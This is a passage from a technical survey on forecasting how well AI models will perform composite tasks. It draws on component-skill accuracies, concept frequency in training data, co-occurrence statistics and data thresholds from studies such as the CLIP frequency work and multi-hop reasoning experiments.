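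Forecasts sometimes fail because they leave out a component skill. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested audio models, including on tasks where they had to use an environmental sound to find the right part of a recording. When the speech became clearer relative to the background, two of the models made fewer errors in ordinary transcription but more errors in the composite task, where the sound they needed as a cue was now harder to hear. A forecast based only on transcription would have predicted an improvement.

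The loss from combining skills also depends on the task. *CDR-Bench* (2026), which tests models on cleaning and labelling data, found only a small loss when models had to detect, locate, classify and correct false statements, because most of the difficulty was already in the individual steps. The loss was much larger when models had to grade a text on several dimensions and get every grade right. On that task, models that were better at the individual grades tended to lose more. A single correction factor for all composite tasks would therefore be unreliable.

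### Skills that work alone but not together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports the most extreme failure of the product rule. The researchers taught new skills to four small language models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each skill was a simple operation on a string of digits, such as moving the first digit to the end or swapping neighbouring digits. Applying these two operations in turn changes 26647378 into 66473782 and then into 66747328.

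For three of the four models, the average accuracy on single skills was 100%, so the product rule predicted 100% for pairs, but the measured averages were 6.8%, 1.8% and 3.1%. For the fourth model, where one skill had failed to train properly in one run, the rule predicted 88.5% and the measured average was 1.1%. When the researchers ran the model twice, using the result of the first operation as the input for the second, average accuracy was between 88% and 100%, so the models could perform both operations, but usually not in a single call.

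The researchers added skills to each model without changing its parameters. For each skill, they trained 20 new input vectors, together called a soft prompt, which act like a passage of text in the prompt but do not correspond to actual words. To combine two skills, the researchers placed the two soft prompts one after the other. They had trained each soft prompt alongside operations that the model already knew, but never alongside another new soft prompt.

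Part of the problem was the position of the blocks relative to the digits. A gap of 20 empty positions between a block and the digits disabled 63 of the 66 trained blocks in that test. The researchers therefore trained new blocks with random or neutral material inserted in half of the examples. On the smallest model, each of these skills scored 100% alone and most still worked with such insertions, but the median accuracy on pairs was only 0.3%.

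Training two blocks together helped only when those same blocks were combined. On two models, skills trained next to fixed partner blocks reached median accuracies of 98% and 95% in combination. When the researchers replaced the partners with other blocks that had learned the same operations, the medians fell to 13% and 0.5%, although each replacement scored at least 90% alone. A model can therefore be highly accurate on a component skill without representing it in a form that another skill can use.

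These results show that the product rule can fail almost completely, but not that it usually fails this badly for skills learned in pretraining. During pretraining, all skills develop in the same changing parameters, and text often uses several of them together. The new blocks did combine well with the operations included in their training, with a median accuracy of 100%. When the 7-billion-parameter model had to edit two different fields of a record, written descriptions of the skills worked about as well in one call as in two for 16 of 18 pairs, while soft prompts failed on all 18. The failures are most directly relevant to developers who add separately trained skills to a finished model, but they are also a reason to test pairs of skills as well as single ones when forecasting the results of pretraining.

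### Which composite tasks improved with model size

The invented-symbol tasks of Xu and colleagues are an older test of the product rule, on skills the models had mostly learned in pretraining. The table compares the product of the two component accuracies with the measured accuracy for three sizes of Llama 2 when the prompt shows no combined examples.

| Composite task | 7 billion parameters: product, measured | 13 billion: product, measured | 70 billion: product, measured |
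|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize a word and add one to a number | 98%, 74% | 77%, 69% | 99%, 97% |
| Add two numbers written as words and capitalize the answer | 72%, 3% | 88%, 23% | 98%, 44% |
| Capitalize words and swap them | 99%, 7% | 100%, 1% | 100%, 37% |
| Apply two arithmetic rules in turn | 0%, 0% | 18%, 1% | 39%, 1% |

The product rule worked well for the largest model on the first task, where each skill applies to a different part of the input. Xu and colleagues call such tasks separable, and found that larger models generally did better on them. When both skills applied to the same material, accuracy on the second task rose steadily with size, but accuracy on the two arithmetic rules combined stayed near zero even though the models became much better at each rule. On the third task, the smallest model already scored 99% or 100% on the component skills, so those scores could not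 have predicted any of the change at larger sizes.

The largest models here date from 2023 and are far less capable than current ones, but the difficulty persisted in the next generation. Liu and colleagues, whose models included the newer Llama 3.3 70B, found that models tended to perform only one operation because they matched the symbols in the query to examples of a single skill. Recognizing that a query needs both skills is therefore a separate component skill, which tests of only capitalizing and swapping do not measure.

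### Forecasting the shortfall separately

A better procedure keeps the product but does not treat it as the final forecast. The forecaster first lists the components, including any step that selects or recognizes what to do, and measures each one in the same format as the composite task. If the composite answer has to be immediate, the component answers should be too. Multiplying the accuracies gives the predicted product. The forecaster then measures the composite task itself in existing models and calculates

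r = measured composite accuracy / predicted product

If r is 1, the rule holds exactly. If r is 0.4, the model succeeds only 40% as often as the rule predicts. An r above 1 suggests that errors overlap, or that the model is guessing or using a shortcut. The forecast for a new model is its expected product multiplied by its expected r.

When the tester can ask the exact component questions that belong to each composite question, the share of composite questions for which the model gets every part right is a better starting point than the product, because it already accounts for overlapping errors. With this share in place of the product, the shortfall 1 − r is the compositionality gap, apart from lucky answers.

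On the task of adding numbers written as words and capitalizing the answer, r rises from 0.04 to 0.26 to 0.45 across the three Llama 2 models. The product has already reached 98%, so a larger model can improve substantially only if r continues to rise. The older Llama 1 models show that it may not. On the same task, r was about 0.05 at 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.32 at 30 billion. At 65 billion it was 0.02, although the model scored 99% on both components. A forecaster working from the three smaller models would have expected an improvement and discovered the error only by testing the largest model on the composite task. Xu and colleagues suspected that some unknown effect of pretraining caused the drop.

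The shortfall is more predictable within one model than between models. Li and colleagues compared how much accuracy each question lost in prompts of different lengths. Within a model, the losses had a correlation of 0.81 across prompt lengths, so measurements on short prompts helped identify the questions that would lose the most accuracy in longer ones. Between different models, the correlation was only 0.24, though it was 0.56 between two models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. This suggests that forecasters should estimate r separately for each kind of task, using models as similar as possible to the planned model.

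The method is least useful when no existing model can do the composite task. Karmim's models scored 97% on single facts, so the product rule predicts about 94% on two-fact questions, but the measured accuracy was 1%. While r stays near zero, a forecaster can't tell from it when it will rise, or whether it ever will. Once r has begun to rise, the forecast still needs a range for both the product and r. If the forecaster expects a product between 90% and 96% and an r between 0.3 and 0.7, composite accuracy could be anywhere from 27% to 67%. Testing the components more precisely would hardly narrow that range.

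## Forecasting from how often concepts appear in the training data

A forecaster can measure accuracy on the component skills only after a model has been trained, but a developer can count the examples of each concept before training begins. If accuracy on a combination depends in a regular way on how often its parts appear, a forecaster could use the dataset alone to predict which concepts a model trained on it will be able to combine.

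This method starts from the log-linear trend between concept frequency and performance that Udandarao and colleagues reported in 2024. They took their 4,029 concepts from 27 tests (17 of image classification, 2 of matching images with captions, and 8 of image generation). A concept was usually a class name, such as a species of fish, or a noun from a test caption. They tested 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators, and searched five training datasets for the concepts. The largest dataset has 400 million pairs of images and captions.

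To count a concept, the researchers looked it up in an index of all the captions and ran a tagging program, RAM++, on the images to record which of the concepts each one showed. They counted a training example only if the concept was in both the caption and the image. This matters because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and image had no concept in common. The researchers set the tagger to avoid wrong tags even if it missed some correct ones, so the counts are probably too low for many concepts.

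They then grouped the concepts by frequency, dropped groups with very few concepts, and averaged performance within each remaining group. The table gives the average classification accuracy for CLIP models with the same image network, ViT-B-16, trained on four different datasets.

| Training dataset | No examples found | 1–10 examples | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
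| CC-3M (3 million pairs) | 4% | 12% | 17% | 27% | 39% |
| CC-12M (12 million) | 16% | 26% | 32% | 46% | 57% |
| YFCC-15M (15 million) | 21% | 25% | 30% | 39% | 46% |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 52% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

Two controls support the trend. The first tested whether models do better on frequent concepts only because more of the training images for those concepts closely resemble the test images. The researchers removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a dataset of 200 million. A model trained on the rest scored much lower overall, but its accuracy still rose log-linearly with frequency. The second control used 30 million artificial images and captions with a very different mix of concepts from the web, and the trend appeared there too.

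The evidence is weaker for image generators. The main measure was an automatic score for how attractive the images were, and human ratings from an earlier benchmark did not follow the trend consistently. Udandarao and colleagues also asked six people to judge generated portraits of 360 public figures, and the portraits were more accurate for people whose names appeared more often in the training data.

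### What a log-linear trend costs

In the LAION-400M row, accuracy rises by about 6 points for each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency. Suppose a model recognizes some concept 50% of the time and the developer wants 80%. Gaining those 30 points would take five tenfold increases, or 100,000 times as many examples. If the dataset had 1,000 examples of the concept, it would need 100 million, a quarter of the size of LAION-400M.

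For a slope of b points per tenfold increase, a gain of d points multiplies the required number of examples by

10^(d/b)

Because the slope b is in the exponent, a small error in it greatly changes the estimate of how much data is needed. With a slope of 5 points, the same gain takes a million times as many examples, and with a slope of 7 it takes about 19,000 times as many. A log-linear fit therefore predicts the accuracy from a given amount of data much better than it predicts the amount of data needed for a given accuracy.

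The line is also less reliable for very common concepts. For the two smallest datasets, accuracy dipped among concepts with more than 10,000 examples. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that many of these are words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "bear", or broad words such as "dog", which covers many breeds that the tests treat as separate classes. If so, counting these words doesn't accurately measure how often each concept appears.

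### Objects that never occurred together

Udandarao and colleagues counted individual concepts. Wiedemer and colleagues used the same counting method to study combinations, starting with 945 nouns from the captions of two photograph collections, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K. They kept a test item as a new combination if no training example contained all of its objects but each object appeared individually at least once in the training data, so each training dataset had its own test set. They could assume the combinations were plausible because the test photographs are real.

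They next gave each item a single frequency, the geometric mean of the frequencies of its n objects:

F = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

The reason for using the geometric mean is a version of the product rule. A simple search engine could find images with the first object, then search those for the second. Its chance of success would be the product of its chances on each object, and the geometric mean also multiplies the objects' contributions.

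A model succeeded on an item if the right image or caption was among its top ten choices. After removing items with extreme values of F, the researchers fitted a logistic curve for the probability of success. If the curve's input is the logarithm of F, every tenfold increase in F multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. For example, if the odds double each time and a model has a 50% chance of success at F = 100, its chance is 67% at 1,000, 80% at 10,000 and 89% at 100,000. Each gain is smaller than the one before. The best CLIP models showed this flattening, while the others were still on the nearly straight part of the curve.

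The researchers tested eleven models, which used two types of image network and five training datasets, including the artificial one. The relation between F and success was statistically significant in every case. The models did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones when finding the image for a caption, but slightly worse when finding the caption for an image.

This is good evidence that CLIP can recognize objects in new combinations, but the test is easier than it may seem. A training photograph of a dog beside a suitcase does not count as showing the pair if its caption mentions only the dog, so some of the "new" combinations may have been in the training images. The problem is probably worst in the caption-finding test, where 89% to 98% of items passed the filter, largely because captions leave out background objects. In the image-finding test, 17% to 44% passed. An item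 with three objects also counts as new if the three never occurred together, even if every pair of them did.

A model may not always need to recognize every object, either. If only eight photographs in a collection show a giraffe, a model can put the right one in its top ten for "a giraffe beside a bicycle" without recognizing the bicycle.

The method also covers only which objects are present. It gives the same forecast for "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" because both have the same objects and the same F. Wiedemer and colleagues expect similar results for simple pairs of an object and an attribute, but think performance may be harder to predict when a model has to attach different attributes to several objects.

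### Balancing rare and common objects

Adding examples of a rare object raises the geometric mean more than adding the same number of examples of a common one. In the earlier example, where the objects appear 1,000,000 and 100 times and the mean is 10,000, a developer could raise the mean tenfold by adding either 9,900 examples of the rare object or 99 million of the common one. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore advise developers to balance how often objects occur.

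However, the geometric mean and the product rule do not fully agree. Suppose accuracy on each object is 0.1 times the base-10 logarithm of its frequency, in line with the log-linear trend. The table compares the two measures.

| Examples of first object | Examples of second object | Geometric mean | Product of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
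| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |

The first two rows have the same geometric mean, but the product of the two accuracies is a quarter lower when one object is rare. If accuracy followed a power law, the two measures would rank all pairs identically, because f₁^b × f₂^b = (f₁f₂)^b, which depends only on the geometric mean. Under a log-linear trend, the product also depends on how evenly the examples are divided between the two objects.

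A forecaster could test which measure works better by comparing test items with the same mean but different balance. If the product is the better measure, a curve fitted to the mean will overestimate performance on pairs with one rare object. Balancing would then be even more worthwhile than a forecast from the mean would imply. Starting from the second row, adding 9,900 examples of the rare object doubles the product, while adding 99 million of the common one raises it by only a third.

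### When familiar objects are in unusual company

Both measures use only the frequencies of the separate objects. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested whether it also matters how often two objects occur together. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the actual rate with the rate expected by chance:

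PMI = log( p(A and B) / (p(A) × p(B)) )

Suppose that, among a million captions, 1,000 mention a broom and 10,000 mention a kitchen. By chance, about 10 would mention both. If 100 do, the PMI is 2.3, using natural logarithms. If one does, it is −2.3.

Qu and Xie chose 200,000 word pairs with a wide range of PMI in the captions of LAION-400M and generated a picture for each. They then tested whether a CLIP model trained on that dataset could identify one of the two objects. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. If accuracy rises 6 points with each tenfold increase in how often the object itself appears, a gap this large is comparable to a difference of about 200 times in that frequency. Across four models, the gap was only slightly smaller in the largest (13.4 points) than in the smallest (14.8 points).

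Part of the gap could come from the image generator, which may draw unusual pairs badly, so the researchers also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real photographs. The gap between high and low PMI was 10 points on these images, so the generator is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

These results count against treating objects as fully independent, but they are compatible with those of Wiedemer and colleagues. A model with some confusion about one object can still find a matching photograph in ten attempts, but it can't reliably name that object among many classes. A forecaster should use both kinds of count, because PMI alone ranks unseen pairs badly. Among pairs that never occur together, PMI tends to be lowest when both objects are common, since chance would then predict the most joint examples, yet models usually recognize common objects best.

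### Predicting a model trained on more data

All of these results are cross-sectional fits. Neither Udandarao and colleagues nor Wiedemer and colleagues used a fitted line to predict how a model trained on a larger dataset would perform. Wiedemer and colleagues compared frequencies only within one dataset of fixed size.

A rough retrospective check against the published accuracies suggests that a concept's frequency alone is not enough to forecast accuracy. For concepts with 100 to 1,000 examples, accuracy was 27% in the model trained on CC-3M but 61% in the one trained on LAION-400M. If frequency alone determined accuracy, these figures would be about the same. In the CC-3M model, accuracy rises by 9 points for each tenfold increase in examples, so at that rate a concept would need about 5,000 times as many examples to reach 61%. A likely reason for the gap is that a larger dataset also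 improves the model's general ability to interpret images and captions, which helps with every concept.

A comparison of two large datasets is more encouraging. Udandarao and colleagues built the Let It Wag! test from 290 of the rarest concepts and used it to test models trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B, about five times as large. If every concept became five times as frequent, a slope of 6 points per tenfold increase in frequency would predict a gain of about 4 points.

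| Image network | Trained on LAION-400M | Trained on LAION-2B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 32.9% | 41.8% | 8.9 points |
| ViT-B-16 | 39.1% | 44.2% | 5.1 points |
| ViT-L-14 | 46.6% | 51.0% | 4.4 points |

The prediction is close for two of the networks, but for the third it is less than half the actual gain. Three cases are too few to establish much, and the models may have differed in other ways, such as training time. A proper forward forecast would require training models on samples of, say, 10, 30 and 100 million pairs, estimating how the whole line moves as the dataset grows, and recording a prediction for 400 million pairs before training that model.

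### More examples or more combinations

Frequency may help predict when models combine concepts partly because it tracks variety. On the web, an object that appears in more images probably also appears beside more kinds of other objects. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated frequency from variety by training image networks from scratch on simple pictures. Each network had to name two properties, such as colour and shape. If each property has n possible values, there are n² combinations, and the researchers chose how many combinations (k) to include in training for each value.

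With three values of each property and two training combinations per value, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations but often failed on new ones. In a test with coloured digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78 percentage points. When the researchers then used only one combination per value and quadrupled the number of training images, accuracy was still 60 to 80 points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones.

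That experiment is an extreme case. If every red object is a circle and every circle is red, nothing in the images shows which property "red" refers to, so more of the same images can't help. It is still a clear counterexample to forecasting from frequency alone, because quadrupling the number of examples of each concept didn't solve the problem.

Adding combinations worked much better. When training covered less than 10% of the possible combinations, accuracy on the rest was near chance. It reached 60% to 80% when training covered between a quarter and three quarters, and passed 90% on most datasets when coverage was higher still. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the version of each network that scored best on the test itself.

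In theory, much less coverage could be enough. Suppose a network represents every picture as the sum of one list of numbers for its colour and another for its shape. It can then work out an unseen combination by arithmetic:

blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

Uselis and colleagues proved that, under this and some further conditions, seeing two combinations per value is enough for a network to handle the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, training on 20 combinations would let it handle the other 80. But the networks came close to this additive structure only after training on most of the combinations. CLIP and DINOv2, two kinds of model pretrained on large image collections, partly had this structure. The best pretrained model was over 90% accurate on some properties in each dataset, but none was that accurate consistently. A forecaster who assumes the theoretical minimum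 would therefore predict the ability much too early.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with abstract tasks. In one set-up, they defined 16 modules, each a table of numbers, and made each task by adding together as many as three of them to form a small mathematical function. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16. They trained ordinary neural networks on some of the tasks and tested them on others. The networks learned to do the unseen tasks, and larger networks did better when there was enough data. The number of training tasks the networks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks.

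This worked only if every module appeared in the training tasks and no group of modules appeared only with one another. If modules 1 to 8 never occur with modules 9 to 16, several rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers on tasks that mix the two groups. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few very rare ones reduced performance. This supports the advice to add examples of rare components and suggests there is little need to remove common ones.

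The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, since Uselis and colleagues also found that networks generalize once training includes enough combinations. Both used artificial data, where the researchers could list every component. Nobody has such a list for real data, so Redhardt and colleagues leave open which real datasets provide enough coverage. A forecaster can at least count how many other concepts each concept appears with, and check whether new data adds new pairings or only repeats existing ones.

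### Frequency in language models

Recent studies of language models find similar trends for single facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appear in OLMo's training data, which is public, with how well the language model recalled them at six checkpoints. The logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. The relation appeared early in training and grew stronger.

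What to count matters too. *LMEnt* (2025) compared several predictors of accuracy on factual questions, including the popularity of a question's subject, measured by views of its Wikipedia page. The best predictor was the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer. To forecast whether a model can answer how old Nikola Tesla was when he died, it is therefore probably better to count passages that mention both Tesla and 86 than to count all passages about Tesla. A two-hop question needs a separate count for each hop.

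Models can forget facts they see often during training. In *LMEnt*, models both learned and forgot more about frequent facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained existing models further on documents with updated facts. Frequency was the best predictor of whether a model learned an update, but knowledge about frequent entities typically improved for a few passes through the documents and then declined. The models learned little about rare entities at any point. A forecast based on frequency should therefore specify when during training it applies.

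When the training data is secret, forecasters can count concepts in a public dataset instead. Qu and Xie found that PMI from LAION-400M predicted accuracy at least as well for a system built on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is secret, as for one built on a model trained on LAION-400M. Forecasters can also estimate frequencies from the model itself. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how well a simple linear formula reproduces the model's internal step from a subject to an answer. It then used these measurements to estimate the answer's frequency. The estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 for estimates based only on the model's output probabilities. The method could not reliably estimate how often the subject and answer occurred together, which is the more useful count.

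Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied a composite task, such as deciding whether France or Brazil is larger. The model has to recall both areas and compare them. Early in training, models tended to choose whichever country they had seen more often. Here that is France, with 212 million mentions in the training data to Brazil's 67 million, although Brazil is larger. But larger countries generally have more mentions, so a model can use this shortcut to score above chance, and its accuracy then rises with frequency even though it isn't comparing areas. Asking which country is smaller exposes the shortcut, because a model that still picks the more frequent name will usually be wrong.

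After this phase, models typically favoured either the first or the last country in the question, and some later learned to compare the areas. To test the effect of frequency directly, the researchers trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on text that mentioned all countries about equally often. These models relied less on frequency and learned the comparison sooner. This supports balancing how often concepts appear, although selecting text to even out the mentions also changed the topics covered.

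Entity frequency still could not have predicted which models would learn the task. The four sizes of OLMo-2 tested were all trained on largely the same kind of text, but the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas correctly. The 32-billion-parameter model began comparing them correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about 1 trillion.

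The models also needed enough text that made the comparison itself. Chan and colleagues trained their small models on 1.1 billion tokens and varied the share of sentences comparing two countries. Models trained with no such sentences, or with a share of 0.01% (about 110,000 tokens), never learned to compare areas. Models began to do so after about 2,500 training steps when the share was 0.1%, and within the first 1,000 steps when it was 1%. At least 99% of the text was ordinary in every case, and the early preference for frequently mentioned countries was almost identical.

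## Estimating how much data a combination needs

Chan's small models learned to compare countries' areas only when their training text contained enough comparisons. If forecasters could calculate such thresholds in advance, they could count the relevant examples in a dataset and predict which combinations a model trained on it would learn. Researchers have worked out thresholds for several artificial tasks, where they know exactly what there is to learn and how often each part occurs.

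### How separate jumps produce a smooth loss curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation of why a model's loss falls smoothly while individual skills can appear suddenly. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, which they call quanta. A unit might be a single fact or a rule such as continuing a numerical sequence, and a model has either learned it or not. They also assume that models learn the most frequently used skills first and that the frequencies follow a power law. The k-th most common skill is then useful in a share

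p_k = A · k^(−(α+1))

of all examples. The constant A makes the shares add up to 1, and α sets how quickly they shrink.

Suppose a model learns a skill once its training data contain τ examples that use it. Among D examples, about D · p_k use skill k. The rarest skill the model learns, number n, is the one for which D · p_n = τ, so

n = (A · D / τ)^(1/(α+1))

If each example depends on one skill, and learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that use it, the excess loss is proportional to the share of examples whose skill is still missing. Adding up p_k for every k above n gives a total roughly proportional to n^(−α). Substituting the formula for n gives a power law in the amount of data:

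E ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

The table works this out for α = 1 and τ = 100.

| Training examples | Skills learned | Examples whose skill is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 8.1% |
| 100,000 | 24 | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 77 | 0.8% |
| 10,000,000 | 246 | 0.25% |

Each tenfold increase in data divides the excess loss by about 3.2. The 50th skill is useful in about one in 4,100 examples, so the model learns it after about 411,000 examples. Learning it reduces the excess loss by only 2%, which is too little to notice on a loss curve. A forecaster would need the skill's frequency and τ to predict when the model will learn it.

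Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks. In each task, a network received a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to predict whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. The positions differed between tasks, and a code indicated which task to perform. Task frequencies followed a power law. The average loss also fell roughly as a power law, but the network learned each task rather suddenly, and it generally learned the common tasks first.

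The evidence from real language is weaker. In Pythia, a family of openly released language models, the loss on most individual tokens fell at several model sizes instead of just one. Predicting such a token may require many skills, or learning may not come in separate units at all. Michaud and colleagues think the assumption of separate units is probably their riskiest. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters training would adjust to predict each one better. The group sizes fell roughly as a power law with an exponent of 1.24, while the Pythia loss curve implied 1.08. The measured exponent is uncertain by at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is not a strict test of it.

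*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It offers an alternative in which a model starts learning one skill when it has finished learning another. If this is more accurate, when a model learns a skill depends on the skills before it as well as on the skill's own frequency. This matters for composite tasks because a model may gain little from examples of a combination until it has learned the parts. Michaud and colleagues treated skills as independent but acknowledge that a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, might be more realistic.

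A forecaster also has to decide whether repeated text counts toward the data a skill needs. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which extends the theory to training on the same text several times, assumes that repetition does not create new rare skills. If a skill needs 100 different examples and a dataset contains only 40, a model trained on three passes sees examples 120 times, but under this assumption it still cannot learn the skill.

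### Calibrating on one skill to predict others

The value of τ differs between tasks and networks, so a forecaster has to measure it. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, showed that one measurement can be enough when the skills are alike. They used the same kind of odd-or-even task, with five skills and a small two-layer network. In their theory, the learned share of skill k after training time t follows a logistic curve:

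share = 1 / (1 + c · e^(−s · p_k · t))

Here c depends on the starting point, and s depends on how fast the network learns. Every skill follows the same curve, stretched in proportion to the skill's rarity. The researchers set s using a network that learned only one skill, then used the formula to predict when each skill would appear in a network learning all five.

The forecasts for data and network size were calibrated in the same way. A network needed about 800 examples of a skill and about four hidden units (the network's basic computing elements) to learn it. In the experiment with five skills, the most common one made up 59% of the examples and the rarest 4.5%. The theory therefore predicts that the network will fully learn the most common skill after about 1,350 examples in total and the rarest after about 17,700.

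The predictions matched the networks well, but networks took longer than predicted to perfect a skill after it first appeared. They also learned less than predicted from a few examples, so performance rose more steeply as data increased. The predictions for network size were the least reliable, because networks sometimes used their limited capacity on a rarer skill before a more common one. In a transformer, the time skills took to appear also increased with rarity as the theory predicts, and the fifth skill took about 21 times as long as the first.

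This is a good demonstration of calibrating on one skill and predicting the rest, but the conditions were ideal. Nam and colleagues knew every frequency, all the skills were equally difficult, and none depended on another. They note that their theory cannot capture complex interactions among skills, which a forecast of a composite task has to estimate.

### What composition saves

A threshold of this kind gives very different forecasts depending on what the model needs examples of. Suppose two skills each occur independently in 1 of every 10,000 training examples, and a model needs 100 examples of anything it learns.

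| What the model must see 100 times | How often it occurs | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each skill separately | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million |
| The exact pair | 1 in 100 million | 10 billion |
| An exact set of three such skills | 1 in 1 trillion | 100 trillion |

A model that can combine skills it learned separately needs 10,000 times less data for the pair than one that has to learn the pair as a new skill. Real skills are rarely independent, which can reduce the difference. If the two skills occur together 50 times as often as chance would predict, the pair appears 100 times in 200 million examples.

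An intermediate possibility is that a model needs to see each skill used in some combination, but not in every one. If one in a hundred uses of each skill is part of a suitable combination, 100 million examples are enough. Without knowing which of these rules applies, a forecaster can say only that the model needs between 1 million and 10 billion examples.

### When enough pairs connect

Lubana and colleagues derived a threshold for the most favourable case, in which a model infers unseen pairs from the pairs it has seen. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with English-like grammar, 900 entities and 18,000 properties. Entities and properties were divided into ten classes that limited which pairs were valid, so a telephone, for example, could not walk. The model never saw most of the valid pairs and had to infer which entities and properties belonged together.

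The researchers represented the training data as a graph, with entities on one side, properties on the other, and a line between any two that occur together. If the data link "man" to "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" only to "walk", a path runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic". The model could use this path to infer that a lawyer can be stoic. If "telephone" and "ring" are linked only to each other, no path connects either word to the rest. Entities and properties joined by paths form a connected component.

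With few lines, the graph consists of many small components. As lines are added at random, a large component forms quite suddenly, a change that physicists call percolation. A simple argument gives the threshold. If there are E entities and K properties, and each possible line is present with probability p, an entity has about pK properties, and each of these leads to about pE other entities. One entity therefore leads to about p²EK others. If that number is above 1, the component keeps growing, so the threshold is p = 1/√(EK). The total number of possible lines is EK, so the number needed is

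EK / √(EK) = √(EK)

Each class in the experiment had 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which make 162,000 possible pairs. A large component should form after about 400 of them, or 0.25%.

The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps, and which subjects, verbs and objects go together at around 1,000 steps. It matched entities with descriptive properties poorly until roughly 10,000 steps, then began to improve steadily. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorizing pairs would have given about 15% accuracy on this test, and 20% at best. The model reached 30% to 35%, so it was accepting valid pairs it had not seen.

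They then changed the number of properties and measured how far the point of improvement moved. The theory predicts that the number of training steps needed grows with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should take twice as many steps. The results fitted this well. But the theory did not hold for a harder task, in which the model had to put the scrambled words of a descriptive sentence back in order. The steps needed for that ability to appear grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties would take eight times as many steps. When the researchers doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for either exponent.

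The experiment therefore supports a threshold for learning which concepts fit together, but not for using what was learned in a further task. Even where the theory works, it predicts how the threshold moves but not the number of training steps, so a forecaster would first have to observe the improvement in at least one model.

### Longer chains need many more examples

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much data a model needs when it has to see examples of the combined task. They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on facts about invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" The model had to answer immediately. The test questions used combinations of facts that were not in the training questions.

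The larger dataset had 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", and the smaller had 250 people and 10 relations. With 20,000 two-hop training questions on the larger dataset and 4,000 on the smaller, the model answered more than 99% of new two-hop questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy on longer chains and gives the number of training questions as a multiple of those two-hop numbers. A dash means there were not enough possible questions.

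| Training questions | Larger set, 3 hops | Larger set, 4 hops | Smaller set, 3 hops | Smaller set, 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.5% | 2.0% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| 2× | 3.1% | 2.6% | 12.6% | 6.2% |
| 5× | 4.9% | 3.1% | 99.9% | 6.7% |
| 10× | 94.6% | 3.7% | 100% | 9.2% |
| 20× | 100% | 4.0% | – | 96.4% |
| 50× | – | 6.3% | – | 100% |
| 100× | – | 100% | – | 100% |

Yao and colleagues counted a task as learned at 80% accuracy. On the larger set, learning the three-hop task took 10 times as many questions as the two-hop set contained, and the four-hop task took 100 times as many. With a million four-hop questions, half as many as it had when it succeeded, the model scored 6.3%, compared with about 1% for guessing. A developer who saw the scores up to that point might well have concluded that the model would never learn the task.

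It is tempting to conclude that each hop multiplies the requirement by ten and that five hops would take 1,000 times the two-hop data. But the researchers tested only a few amounts. The three-hop threshold lies somewhere between 5× and 10×, and the four-hop threshold between 50× and 100×. If the requirement grows by the same factor from four hops to five as from three to four, the five-hop threshold is

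T₅ = T₄² / T₃

This gives 250 (50²/10) to 2,000 (100²/5) times the two-hop data, or 5 million to 40 million questions. The same calculation for the smaller dataset gives 20 to 200 times. The two-hop result doesn't narrow the range much, because the model succeeded with the only amount of data tested and might have needed less.

More closely spaced tests would narrow the estimate considerably. If a forecaster knows T₃ and T₄ each to within a factor of f, the formula gives T₅ to within a factor of f³. Here f is 2, so the highest estimate of T₅ is 8 times the lowest. Testing amounts of data 10% apart would reduce that ratio to about 1.3, but the forecaster would still be assuming constant growth based on only two thresholds.

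### Relations, depth and the order of training

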